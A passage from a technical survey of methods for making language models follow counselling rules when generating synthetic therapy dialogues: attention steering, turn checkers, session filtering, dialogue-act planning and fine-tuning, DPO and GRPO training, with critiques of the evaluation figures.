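Other remedies change how the model processes the instruction. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores standing instructions separately and includes them in each new prompt. In its published example, the rule is to begin every reply with the letter "r". Both this system and an ordinary one followed the rule at turn 1 and broke it at turn 4, but only the new system followed it at turn 10. A single conversation is little evidence of how often this would happen.

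Robinette and colleagues increased the weight of the instruction in the model's attention calculation. At 50 exchanges, after a planted lapse, this raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 32% to 81%, compared with 76% from repeating the rule after each lapse. In the smaller Gemma 7B it lowered compliance from 58% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give a proper answer, and at higher settings that model produced gibberish. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, extra attention to the instruction made a small model more likely to start writing about the instruction when it had to produce a long text. In a counselling dialogue, a model that began discussing its rule on open questions would be worse than one that occasionally broke it.

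*DIAL* (2026) takes a more flexible approach. A small added network adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes each token, and a setting, α, controls how strongly the model follows an instruction. During training, the network learns to approximate a mixture of the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

*P*(next token) ∝ *P*(without)^(1 − α) × *P*(with)^α.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting. Suppose a counsellor model is about to either stop or add a question, and would add the question 80% of the time without the rule and 50% with it. At α = 2, the chance of a question falls to 20%, and at α = 0.5 it rises to 67%. The mixture becomes less coherent above α = 2, so training uses values between 0.5 and 2.

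The added network refers to the instruction separately at every token, so the instruction doesn't get further away as the conversation grows. This should help if fading attention causes drift, though the model could still copy a long history of bad examples. In tests, models expressed a requested persona more strongly at higher steering settings, and combining steering with ordinary prompting improved compliance with rules that a program can check. Steering slowed generation by no more than 4%.

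All the methods that alter a model's internal activity require access to that activity. A group that runs open models on its own machines, like Vu's, could use them, but a group that generates sessions through a company's service, as Gong's did with GPT-4o, could not. Stronger adherence also suits some counselling rules better than others. A model can hardly follow a word limit too closely, but one made to follow "check in periodically" more strongly might check in at every turn.

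## Checks and limits applied by code

A program can enforce some rules even when the model doesn't follow them. In role-play, the program tests each turn a model drafts before the other speaker receives it. If a draft fails, the program discards it and prompts the model for another. Rejected drafts never enter the conversation history, so the model can't imitate them later, which removes one likely cause of drift. The method works only for faults that a program can detect, and every rejected draft adds time and expense.

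### Testing each turn

Qiu and Lan used a test of this kind when they generated SimPsyDial. GPT-4 sometimes wrote very long counsellor replies, even though the prompt asked for one or two sentences, so the program accepted a reply only if it had at most 200 Chinese characters and contained no line breaks or numbered items. The second condition rejects the lists of advice that chatbots tend to write.

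The 200-character limit is loose. It removes the extreme cases, but counsellor turns in SimPsyDial still average 70.8 characters, almost three times the average of 26.1 in the real sessions that Qiu and Lan use for comparison. A much lower limit would bring the average down, but GPT-4 would exceed it more often.

A cap on the number of tokens a model may generate is a cruder way to limit length. Vu and colleagues capped three of their seven models at 256 tokens per reply, three at 512 and QwQ at 2,048. Their prompt's limit of 64 words is roughly 85 tokens, so even the lowest cap allows replies about three times as long as the limit. A cap of 85 tokens would enforce the rule but would cut some replies off mid-sentence. Checking each complete draft and generating a new one if it is too long avoids this.

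The response to a fault can also depend on its severity. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that explain discharge instructions to a simulated hospital patient. A small model reviews every patient turn. After a minor or moderate fault, the program adds a correction to the patient's next prompt. After a severe one, such as a sustained slip out of character, it regenerates the turn up to twice and then stops the session. It never corrects the explaining model, because that is the model under test. Likewise, researchers can regenerate a bad counsellor turn when producing training data, but they have to keep it when evaluating the counsellor.

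### The cost of redrawing

Suppose a session has 20 counsellor turns and each draft passes with probability 0.9. If the program redraws only the turns that fail, it needs 20/0.9, or about 22, drafts on average. If it can only accept or reject whole sessions, about 12% pass (0.9²⁰), so it needs about eight sessions, or 165 counsellor turns, for each one it keeps. In role-play, it could instead abandon a session at the first failure and start again, which takes about 72 turns for each session kept.

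| Chance that a draft passes | Redraw the failed turn | Restart at the first failure | Redraw finished sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 72 | 165 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 429 | 1,735 |

The last column usually applies to scripts, because the model generates the whole session at once. A strict rule that is easy to enforce in role-play can therefore be impractical in a script.

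These figures assume that every draft has the same chance of passing, independently of the others. Suppose instead that 18 of the turns pass 95% of the time, while the two that have to summarise the session and set homework pass only 45% of the time. The average is still 0.9, and redrawing failed turns takes only slightly more drafts, about 23. But with a limit of two retries per turn, as in *DischargeBench*, about 31% of sessions would fail, compared with only about 2% if all turns were equally hard.

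Redrawing also requires some randomness in the model's output, since a model that always picks the most likely next token will write the same bad draft again. A group that redraws turns should record what share of first drafts failed. This gives the compliance rate for the prompt alone, without any extra runs.

### A short checker

The checker below tests a new counsellor draft against three rules from earlier. The first is the 64-word limit. The second allows closing questions in at most half of the turns, checked here as three of any six, and never in three turns in a row. The third is the six-turn test for periodic check-ins.

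```python
def check(turns, is_checkin):
    # turns: accepted counsellor turns, then the new draft
    faults = []

    if len(turns[-1].split()) >= 64:
        faults.append("too long")

    asks = [t.rstrip().endswith("?") for t in turns]
    if sum(asks[-6:]) > 3 or sum(asks[-3:]) == 3:
        faults.append("too many closing questions")

    checks = [is_checkin(t) for t in turns]
    if checks[-1] and any(checks[-3:-1]):
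        faults.append("check-in too soon")
    if len(turns) >= 6 and not any(checks[-6:]):
        faults.append("check-in overdue")

    return faults
```

An empty list means the draft passes. Code alone can test length and closing questions and calculate the spacing between check-ins. But `is_checkin` needs a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to detect whether a turn contains a check-in, because a list of phrases such as "is that right" would miss many of them.

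The classifier's mistakes end up in the dataset, and redrawing makes them more common. Suppose a check-in is overdue and 20% of the counsellor's drafts contain one. The classifier accepts 90% of the drafts with a check-in and 5% of those without. Out of 100 drafts, 18 pass correctly and 4 pass by mistake, so almost a fifth of the accepted turns have no check-in. If the group then measures compliance with the same classifier, it will find no violations, so people need to label a sample of the accepted turns independently.

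Classifying what clients do may be harder still. In Qi and Inaba's study, two people labelling client utterances agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.67 for counsellor utterances. The model's agreement with each of them was about 0.55. A test for premature disclosure or instant agreement would need labels of this kind.

The rules can also leave the counsellor with few acceptable replies. Suppose turns 1, 2 and 5 ended in questions and none of the first five contained a check-in. The sixth turn must then contain a check-in but may not end in a question. "Tell me if I've got that wrong" would pass, but most check-ins are questions, so the program may reject many drafts before it accepts one. Not counting check-ins as closing questions would avoid the problem.

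Checking whether turns end in a question mark is a poor way to detect interrogation. A counsellor can pass the check by adding a remark such as "It might help" after each question, or by phrasing questions as requests, such as "Tell me how many hours you sleep." Counting every question mark would catch the questions followed by remarks but not the requests, and it would penalise a counsellor who asks "Where would you like to start?" Redrawing favours whatever passes the check, so a weak check can fill the dataset with disguised questions.

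### Deciding when a session ends

Most role-play programs stop at an end marker or a maximum length, which is 50 exchanges in Qiu and Lan's program. The published algorithm of Vu and colleagues has a minimum length but no maximum, so the dialogue would continue indefinitely if the counsellor didn't write the marker.

These conditions are easy to get wrong. The loop in Qiu and Lan's paper continues while the session is not at its maximum length *or* the counsellor has not ended it. As printed, it could stop only if the marker arrived exactly at exchange 50. Their sessions average 13 exchanges, so they evidently ran a different program.

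If a program enforces a minimum length by ignoring early end markers, a counsellor's goodbye at exchange 10 may stay in the history, and the speakers have to carry on after it. Rejecting the farewell and generating the turn again is cleaner. In *Move by Move*, the simulated client ends the chat by calling a tool, and the prompt gives an "absolute minimum" of 40 turns in capital letters. A program could enforce that minimum by refusing the call until turn 40.

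Other groups have a separate model decide when to stop. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which compares several client simulators, a moderator model reads the conversation and ends it when, for example, the client accepts a workable suggestion or wants to leave. Using one moderator keeps the criteria the same for every simulator. Conversations can also run for no more than 50 turns.

Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, decide where each dialogue should end only after generating it. They let each dialogue run to a fixed length, which often produced repeated farewells, reopened topics and clients who kept returning to the same points. A model judge then reads the whole dialogue and picks the turn where it should have ended. They warn the judge in its prompt that phrases such as "ending a relationship" or "next time this situation occurs" do not mean that the session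 is over, a mistake that a program searching for farewell words could easily make.

Truncation can repair a session that runs too long, but it can also hide a counsellor's failure. For clients who resist, the judge may cut the dialogue once it becomes circular or stops making progress. Qin's group uses these dialogues to compare 19 counsellor models, and the cut may remove the turns that show a counsellor failing to get a client unstuck. The judge may also cut when the client accepts a suggestion, which removes any doubts the client raises later.

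### Filtering finished sessions

Scripts are usually checked only once they are complete. *Cactus* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two filters for the CACTUS dataset. The first removed sessions with fewer than 20 or more than 35 turns and those with missing speaker labels, which left 96.4% of the original sessions. GPT-3.5 then scored the rest on six items from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and the researchers discarded sessions that averaged below 5 out of 6. After both filters, 86.3% of the original sessions remained, so the researchers generated about 1.16 sessions for each one they kept, far fewer than in the example above, where every turn had to pass.

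The length filter also made the dataset more uniform. Qi and Inaba counted between 10 and 17 exchanges per session in CACTUS, compared with 9 to 120 in the human-based sessions in PsyDial. CACTUS therefore gives a model no examples of long sessions, or of sessions that end early because the client leaves.

The filters may have removed difficult clients too. Lee and colleagues gave each client a positive, neutral or negative attitude, and sessions with these clients make up 35.6%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the final set. If the three attitudes were equally common at the start, the filters kept about 92% of the positive clients and 78% of the negative ones. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but it is plausible because a session with a defensive client can easily look less collaborative to a judge.

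Lee and colleagues found that filtering improved the counselling skills of the model they trained. However, they measured those skills with the same six items they had used to choose the training sessions, so the result is weak evidence about other aspects of counselling. The strictness of the threshold also depends on which model scores the sessions. The sessions that Mandal and colleagues generated with their chosen method average about 4.6 on these items when GPT-4o scores them, so a typical one would fail a threshold of 5. They aren't necessarily worse than the CACTUS sessions, because a different model scored those.

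A quality filter can also check the therapist's conduct, though only loosely. *PSY-STEP* (2026) filters sessions with eight items from the same scale, including one on whether the therapist asks for feedback and checks understanding. A session with a high score probably contains check-ins, but the score doesn't show how far apart they are. *CATCH* combines code with a model: it searches for technical terms by keyword, uses DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether a statement contains too many, and rewrites the statement if so. This avoids discarding the rest of the session, but the rewritten turn should go through the other checks again.

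### Controlling when the client can disclose something

A session can pass all these tests and still have bad timing. Suppose the sleepless client finally says that she lost her last job after a mistake in a meeting. If a check-in is overdue, the checker will reject a good reflection and accept "Does this pace feel all right?" The tests would also miss the low responsiveness that Gong and colleagues measured in synthetic sessions, because none of them compares the counsellor's turn with what the client has just said.

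Code can control disclosure better by limiting what the client model knows. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, built simulated smokers whose prompts at first contain only background information, without their reasons for quitting, obstacles or possible next steps. After each counsellor turn, the program adds at most one of these items to the client's prompt, and only if the counsellor has asked about that kind of item. If the counsellor asks about three or more kinds at once, the program adds nothing. It also withholds possible next steps until the client has expressed enough motivation to change.

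With this method, the sleepless client couldn't mention the dismissal when asked how many hours she sleeps, because her prompt wouldn't yet contain it. She could still invent something similar. Zhu and colleagues tested their method with 83 client profiles and three counsellor models. Their clients disclosed less information too early and made fewer statements that the profile didn't support than clients who had the full profile from the start.

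The program releases information according to fixed rules, but it relies on classifiers to identify what the counsellor asked for and how the counsellor behaved. If a classifier misclassifies a question, the program may release the wrong item or none. The method also works only in role-play.

The same program makes some sessions end badly because of the counsellor's conduct. The client becomes unwilling to continue if the counsellor hasn't drawn out at least one reason for change and one obstacle within ten client turns, or keeps pressing for commitments too early.

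## Planning each counsellor move before writing it

Planning means choosing a dialogue act for each counsellor turn before writing it. A dialogue act is a label for what the turn does, such as open question, reflection or short acknowledgement. A program can count these labels and correct the balance of questions and reflections before the model writes any text. By contrast, a checker can reject a third question in a row without specifying what should replace it. Planning works only if the labels are well chosen and the text matches them.

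### Choosing the act first

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version in *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies*. Their models predicted the next code in a motivational interviewing scheme, then wrote a counsellor turn to match. Experts judged that the wording followed the code more closely than it did under an ordinary prompt. With a code in the prompt, GPT-4's replies were less than half as long on one dataset and 40% shorter on another, perhaps because a model that only has to reflect has less reason to add advice and a question. But Llama 2's replies got longer.

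Later systems add more steps. The system in *PsyProbe* (2026) writes a goal, key points and style hints for each act before writing the reply. In *CAMI* (2025), the model writes one reply for each chosen strategy and another that combines them, then picks the most coherent. Choosing by coherence can undo the plan, since a reply that reflects and also asks a question may well seem more coherent than a plain reflection.

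### Learning a plan from human sessions

These systems choose one turn at a time. Qi and Inaba plan the whole session, for both speakers. Their framework, CounselTraj, expands short synthetic dialogues into sessions of realistic length. They built the planner in four steps:

1. They selected 1,006 sessions from KokoroChat, the Japanese role-plays between trained counsellors. Each had at least 80 messages and a feedback score of at least 80 from the person playing the client.
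2. Gemini models labelled each message with one of 14 client acts or 11 counsellor acts.
3. One of the same Gemini models condensed each session into a Chinese dialogue of about 25 turns. It rewrote the client to sound like a typical synthetic one, who is wordy, well organised and open about the problem from the start.
4. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the full sequence of human acts from the condensed version.

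The third step deliberately produces the kind of client the project wants to avoid. The planner will later receive ordinary synthetic dialogues, so it must learn to derive a human sequence of acts from each one.

To plan a new session, a program adds one act at a time, alternating between the speakers. It gives each possible act this score:

4.0*L* + 0.08 log *P*₁ + 0.12 log *P*₂ + 0.01 log *P*₃ + 1.18*C* + 0.50*F* + 0.52*D* − 1.85*R*

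*L* is the log-likelihood that the trained planner assigns to the act. The three *P* terms, taken from the labelled human sessions, are the act's frequency in that fifth of a session, its frequency after the previous act, and its overall frequency for that speaker. *C* and *F* are hand-written adjustments for the client's problem and the point in the session. For instance, emotional words in the short dialogue favour reflections, and the middle of a session favours suggestions. *D* rewards acts that have not appeared recently, and *R* penalises repetition. The program also rules out some acts, such as suggestions that come too early. It takes the highest-scoring act if that act leads by more than 0.48, and otherwise samples from the top few.

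The human frequencies have little effect on this score. If counsellors use one act ten times as often as another at some stage, the more frequent act gains only 0.08 × ln 10, or about 0.18, whereas a tenfold difference in the planner's likelihood adds about 9.2. The human sessions therefore influence the plan almost entirely through the planner's training.

None of the 11 counsellor acts is a check-in, so the planner can't schedule one. A check-in act would be easy to add, and the program could then apply the spacing rule suggested earlier while it builds the plan, without rejecting any drafts.

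### Turning a plan into dialogue

Suppose the plan for the sleepless client includes this sequence: open question, short answer, reflection, detailed description, acknowledgement, self-disclosure, reflection. The counsellor asks, "What are the nights like?" and she writes, "Long." The counsellor replies, "They drag, and you're on your own with them." She describes lying awake over that morning's meeting, where she gave a wrong figure and a colleague corrected her. "Mm," the counsellor writes. She adds that a mistake in a meeting got her fired from her last job, and that she keeps waiting for it to happen again. The counsellor says, "So any meeting could be the one that ends this job too."

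The counsellor reflects twice and asks one question, the 2:1 ratio set in the plan. The acknowledgement also leaves the client room to go on, and she uses it to mention the dismissal. A model without a plan would more likely have answered her long message with sympathy and another question.

In CounselTraj, a separate model receives the short dialogue and the plan and writes the whole session as a script. Qi and Inaba describe the plan in the prompt as a reference, "not a rigid template", and the model may depart from it where following it would sound unnatural.

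### A test on 600 dialogues

Qi and Inaba took 200 short dialogues from each of three Chinese synthetic datasets and had one Gemini model expand each dialogue in five ways. The prompt for direct expansion had no plan, but it included almost the same advice about conduct, such as that the counsellor need not summarise and ask a question every time. Two model judges compared the original and its five expansions, in random order, and scored each from 0 to 5. The table shows the average of the scores for the completeness of the session, the counsellor's interventions and the client's engagement.

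| Version | SmileChat | CPsyCounD | PsyDTCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short dialogue | 1.93 | 1.90 | 3.24 |
| Direct expansion | 2.49 | 2.28 | 2.53 |
| Another dialogue's plan | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.25 |
| Plan from a prompted model | 3.29 | 3.58 | 3.97 |
| The same, with three human plans as examples | 3.71 | 3.89 | 3.99 |
| Trained planner | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.18 |

The trained planner did best on all three sources. Even a plan made for a different dialogue beat direct expansion on all three, although on PsyDTCorpus it only matched the original. On average, the unrelated plan gave just over half of the trained planner's gain over direct expansion.

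An unrelated plan still sets a length, an opening and a close, and it forces some variety in what the speakers do. The direct prompt contains an instruction to write a longer dialogue but no target length. The separate scores fit this explanation. Compared with direct expansion, an unrelated plan raised completeness by 1.3 points on average but the score for the counsellor's interventions by only about 0.75. Replacing the unrelated plan with the right one added more to interventions (1.07) than to completeness (0.55). An unrelated plan might schedule a suggestion just after the sleepless client mentions losing her job, so the session would still be complete, but the counsellor would offer a tip about breathing exercises instead of responding to the job loss.

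Qi and Inaba did not give the direct prompt a target length, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from length alone.

The judges may also have been able to tell which dialogues had plans. The writer had to label each line of a planned dialogue with its act, but used no labels in directly expanded dialogues, and the judges' prompt includes advice on how to treat bracketed labels. If the judges saw the labels, comparisons between two planned versions are more reliable than comparisons between planned and direct ones.

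### How often the planned acts appear in the text

As a group, the 600 plans have nearly the same mix of acts as KokoroChat. The finished dialogues may not, because the writer was free to depart from the plan. Qi and Inaba therefore had a model relabel all 600 dialogues and compared the new labels with the planned ones. On average, 57.7% of the acts in the text matched the plan in the right order. This comparison is one of the few direct measures of compliance in research on synthetic counselling.

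The measure finds the longest sequence of acts that appears in the same order in both the plan and the text, ignoring gaps, and divides its length by the number of acts in the text. Suppose the counsellor's plan is question, reflection, acknowledgement, reflection, suggestion, and the text has question, reflection, question, reflection. The longest shared sequence is question, reflection, reflection, so the score is three out of four, or 75%.

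Qi and Inaba call the figure conservative because it counts only exact matches. Labelling errors lower it. Judging by the agreement scores given earlier, two people using these labels disagree on roughly three turns in ten, so even a dialogue that followed its plan perfectly would score well below 100%.

But two features of the measure inflate the figure. Although the paper says that omitted acts count as mismatches, omissions such as the missing suggestion in the example don't lower the score, because the formula divides by the length of the text rather than the length of the plan. Unrelated sequences also match partly by chance. The plans are about as varied as if they used 17 equally common labels, and two random sequences of 87 such labels would score a little over a third. The 57.7% figure is well above that, so the plans probably did shape most of the text. Scoring each dialogue against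 another dialogue's plan would give a proper baseline with little extra work.

The figure also combines both speakers and all the acts, so it could hide a problem such as a counsellor asking every planned question but also adding a question to half of the planned reflections. The paper doesn't report how many counsellor turns in the expanded dialogues end in a question mark, even though it criticises older datasets on this point.

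The writer also fairly often broke a simpler rule in the prompt, which required a valid label on every line. In a separate check of 200 planned dialogues, only 130 had valid labels.

Planning worked better for session length than for turn length. An act label specifies the kind of turn but not how long it should be. Qi and Inaba used the planner to build a dataset of 10,964 sessions written by GPT-5.5. The sessions average 87 turns (about 44 exchanges), which is longer than most human text sessions. But the counsellor's turns average 49 Chinese characters and the client's 39, whereas the counsellors in Qiu and Lan's real sessions write about half as much per turn, and less than their clients.

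### When the chooser has habits too

In role-play, a model can choose the counsellor's next move after reading the client's latest turn. *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a third model call in each exchange, in addition to those for the client and the counsellor. This call classifies the client as leaning towards change, against it or neither, then picks a reflection, a question or "input", which covers information, advice and affirmation. The counsellor prompt requires a reply that strictly follows that choice.

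The paper's "strategy adherence" score measures how closely the overall mix of codes matches an ideal of 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% input and 5% other. It is not a compliance rate, because a session could score perfectly even if every code were in the wrong place. With GPT-5 Nano, adherence was 80.9% with the chooser and 64.2% without it, so choosing codes brought the mix closer to the ideal.

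The ratio of reflections to questions varied widely between models, however. It was 6.3 with Qwen 2.5, 3.6 with GPT-5 Nano, 0.5 with Phi-4 and 0.1 with Llama 3.1 8B. Each model chose its own codes, and the prompt gave no proportions. Choosing a move before writing it doesn't help much if the model making the choice has the same habits as the one writing. CounselTraj avoids some of this problem by training its planner on what human counsellors did.

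The printed sessions also show that a turn's code doesn't prove what the turn does. One turn coded as a reflection ends with "what's the first thing you'll do?", so it would also count as a question under the scoring rules of Moyers and colleagues. If this is common, the reported ratios are too high. The figures for open questions also look doubtful. The paper reports that only 6.9% of GPT-5 Nano's questions were open, but all three questions it prints from the full system begin with "what's" and invite an open answer.

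### Keeping track of both speakers

*CALM-IT* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more information for choosing each move. Before each counsellor turn, a series of prompts updates a summary of the session and the counsellor's estimates of the client's background, emotion, readiness to change, immediate goal and rapport. Another prompt checks whether the conversation has become repetitive. If so, the model selects a way to change direction, such as a summary followed by a question about what matters most. Otherwise, it selects a motivational interviewing move, such as a complex reflection. The model then writes three versions of the turn, and a model trained on AnnoMI picks the most likely one.

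The client model keeps a separate state that tracks its readiness, emotion, rapport and goal. About half the time, it first rates its immediate reaction to the counsellor's last turn from "very bad" to "very good"; otherwise the rating is neutral. It then updates its state and chooses one of 14 actions, such as hesitating, blaming someone else or accepting a plan. The prompt lets rapport rise by at most 0.05 per turn but fall by up to 0.10, so the client can lose trust faster than it gains it.

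The counsellor only has estimates of the client's state, so it can misread the client, as a human counsellor can. If the sleepless client said she was fine and just needed better pillows, the counsellor might infer that she wasn't ready to change anything, and reflect that back before asking about work.

The prompt for selecting moves sets a target of about two reflections per question, but the sessions average 1.03, just over half that. The prompts may partly explain the shortfall. In the prompt for writing the turn, the examples for nine of the 15 moves, including summaries, contain questions. The selection prompt also specifies a ratio of summaries to other moves of about 10:1, which is presumably the wrong way round.

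Nguyen and colleagues compared CALM-IT with three alternatives: the method from *CAMI* paired with a client simulator, a method called KMI, and CALM-IT without state tracking. All used the same DeepSeek model and generated sessions for 686 simulated clients at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 turns. KMI came closest to the preferred ratio of reflections to questions, with 2.05. Removing state tracking lowered CALM-IT's ratio only from 1.03 to 0.92, so tracking the client's state did little to improve it.

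State tracking seems to have helped more with long sessions. Between 30 and 100 turns, scores for whole conversations fell by an average of 1.2% with CALM-IT, 7.1% with KMI and 8.5% with a version of CALM-IT without state tracking. That version reached the full 100 turns in 78% of sessions, compared with 99.7% for CALM-IT. The conversation scores measure qualities such as progress towards the client's goal, so they can't show whether the counsellor followed the rules less often towards the end.

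Counsellor turns were about as long in 100-turn sessions as in 30-turn ones. The average turn was 4% longer in the 100-turn sessions with CAMI, and differed by less than 1% with the other three methods. CALM-IT's prompt includes a target length for every turn, which may have helped keep the length steady. These are averages over whole sessions, so turns could still have grown somewhat longer towards the end.

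The paper's most prominent result is about redirections, in which the counsellor steers the conversation somewhere new. Clients accepted 64.3% of them with CALM-IT, compared with 59.1% for KMI, 55.0% for CAMI and 52.1% without state tracking. A redirection counted as accepted if the client's response was positive or engaged. CALM-IT's counsellor also redirected less often, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as better timing.

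Another explanation is that CALM-IT's clients are easier to redirect. The systems differ in their clients as well as their counsellors, and CALM-IT's client is prompted to acknowledge or engage by default and to prefer a neutral rating over a bad one when unsure. Pairing each counsellor with the same simulated client would separate the two explanations.

### Do plans make sessions mechanical?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering the Compass* that a plan fixed before the session is too inflexible, because good therapy depends on how the client responds. Their system chooses one of eight strategies before each reply. *PSY-STEP* uses a fixed sequence of actions in the stage that explores the problem and a more adaptable plan in the stage that treats it.

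The objection is strong for role-play, where the client may say something the plan didn't cover. It is weaker for CounselTraj, which plans the client's acts too and has one model write the whole script. The greater risk there is that the sessions will all be alike.

Qi and Inaba reply that the plan is only a flexible guide, and they report that all 600 plans were different. The lack of duplicates is weak evidence of variety, because two plans of about 87 acts count as different if a single act differs, and even a fairly repetitive planner would be unlikely to produce the same plan twice. Better evidence is that the plans, taken together, used a slightly more even mix of acts than the human sessions did.

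The plan opens every session with two greetings and closes it with the client's thanks and the counsellor's goodbye. The hand-written rules also favour relief and agreement near the end. Real clients sometimes leave angry or unconvinced without thanking the counsellor, but no client in these dialogues does.

Human raters preferred the planned sessions to the originals, but not to dialogues from professional books. Three psychology students chose the planned session over the short original in 71% to 76% of judgements, depending on the source. They were not shown direct expansions, so they may have preferred the planned sessions only because they were longer. Against the book dialogues, the planned sessions won 28% of judgements, tied 26% and lost 46%.

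Choosing each act during the session doesn't prevent repetition either. In one *StoryMI* session, the client keeps restating a breathing exercise, and the chooser selects a reflection three times in a row. Each time, the counsellor praises a solid plan or a doable step, which a human coder would probably not count as a reflection. The human score for naturalness was 1 out of 5, while the model judge's score was 5.

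CounselTraj's repetition penalty is meant to discourage runs like this, and CALM-IT's prompt forbids using the same strategy three turns in a row. Both control the choice of act but not its wording, so a counsellor could still open every reflection with the same phrase. The counsellor prompt that Meng and colleagues use bans "It sounds like". In the repetitive session, all three replies begin "That sounds like".

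## Training the habits into a model

Prompts, checkers and plans don't change the model, so every new session needs them again. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine which words it produces, so that it can follow a norm without a reminder. Results so far are mixed. Fine-tuning on example sessions has sometimes produced worse counsellors than prompting alone, and training with a reward can create new bad habits.

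### Three ways to train "reflect before asking"

In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Suppose the sleepless client from the earlier examples has just said she goes over meetings at night. One training example would pair the conversation so far with the reply "You're still in the meeting at 3 a.m. What keeps pulling you back?" Training makes each word of that reply slightly more likely in that context. But the example doesn't mark the reflection as the important part, so from a thousand such examples a model could also learn to write two short sentences, or to end every turn with a question.

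Preference training adds a worse reply to the same conversation, such as "It's hard to switch off after work. What keeps pulling you back?" Both replies ask the same question, but only the first reflects what the client said. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version of the method, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(*β*[log *r*(better) − log *r*(worse)]).

Here *r* is the reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the original. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the reflective reply and halves that of the other reply, the loss at *β* = 0.5 falls to 0.41.

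In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies of its own and a program or a judge scores each one, so no example reply is needed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each score with the group's average. If one of four replies reflects before asking a question and earns 1 point, and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The reflective reply is 0.75 above the average, so training makes it more likely and the other three less likely. If none of the four reflects, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

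Projects can combine these methods. *ChatThero* (2025), a system for addiction recovery, uses fine-tuning to teach the structure of a session and then DPO to improve the timing and choice of strategies.

### Trained and prompted counsellors

*ROGERS* (Fernández-Villoch, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2026) compared therapy sessions generated with three kinds of therapist model. One had only instructions, another had instructions and an example, and the third was fine-tuned on counselling datasets. The sessions were assessed with criteria from cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing. Fine-tuning did not consistently improve therapeutic quality, and prompting was the most robust approach.

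A small model did even worse after fine-tuning. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on 50 invented sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people change how they relate to difficult thoughts. Each version then treated the same 150 simulated patients. On fidelity to the therapy, the original model scored 26.3, the fine-tuned one 22.1 and one given a form of preference training 29.5. The three versions ranked in the same order on empathy. Tahir suggests that preference training teaches the process of therapy while fine-tuning copies its content. Fifty sessions is also very little training data, so a larger set might have narrowed the gap.

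*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) compared all the options except reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, using moments when a client argues against changing. A judge compared each version's reply with the original model's and chose which better kept the conversation on the change the client was considering and, separately, which better respected the client's position. A score of 50% means no difference from the original.

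| Version of Qwen3-8B | Better at keeping to the goal (%) | Better at respecting the client (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction, no training | 45 | 81 |
| Fine-tuned on good replies | 35 | 52 |
| DPO against pushy replies | 40 | 61 |

The instruction improved respect for the client far more than either kind of training. Chen and colleagues also conclude that DPO causes the loss of persistence, since the instruction caused no significant loss. This conclusion is less certain, because the margins of error for 45% and 40% overlap and the instruction had a third as many comparisons, which made any loss harder to detect.

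Direct preference optimisation (DPO) with scripted bad replies hardly changed what the model wrote, because it already avoided replies like those. Training worked only when the rejected reply in each pair was one of the model's own failures. A group training a model to reflect before asking a question should therefore take the bad replies from that model.

Reinforcement learning has produced larger gains, from a low starting point. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model conducted ten-turn sessions with simulated patients. A model judge scored each session on nine skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and subtracted penalties for unsafe behaviour. In a later version of the paper, clinicians who didn't know which model they were rating gave average skill scores of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Two larger models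 given only a prompt, o3-mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.65 and 0.61. Training can therefore bring a small model close to a larger prompted one, which is useful for a group that can't send client data to an outside company.

The strongest result for fine-tuning comes from Qi and Inaba, who trained Qwen3.5-9B on the 10,964 sessions they built with their planner. They compared the trained model, CounselTrajLM, with nine public Chinese counselling models. On 1,278 single replies to clients in dialogues from professional books, CounselTrajLM averaged 3.34 out of 5 and the next best model, SoulChat2.0, averaged 3.24. In whole sessions with 100 simulated clients, the gap was wider, at 4.70 to 3.82.

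The comparison didn't include Qwen3.5-9B without the training, so these results don't show that training beats prompting. SoulChat2.0 is based on Qwen2-7B, an older and smaller model, so some of the advantage may come from the newer base model.

### Reflections and questions after training

In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) measured how training changed the balance of reflections and questions. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to write the counsellor's private thoughts about the client's state of mind and which strategy to use. A larger model, with no extra training, then writes the reply. Since transcripts don't record what counsellors were thinking, the researchers used a model to invent thoughts that could have led to the real replies in good AnnoMI sessions. The small model learned from these by fine-tuning and then by GRPO.

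The table shows results from simulated sessions in which GPT-4o wrote the replies.

| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Open questions (% of all questions) | Counsellor's share of the talk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.28 | 91.7 | 42.7 |
| Prompt to choose a strategy first | 0.32 | 95.7 | 45.3 |
| *CAMI* | 0.76 | 97.9 | 39.8 |
| Fine-tuned thoughts | 1.11 | 82.3 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned thoughts, then GRPO | 1.17 | 72.1 | 44.1 |
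| Humans in good AnnoMI sessions | 1.28 | 52.1 | 53.4 |

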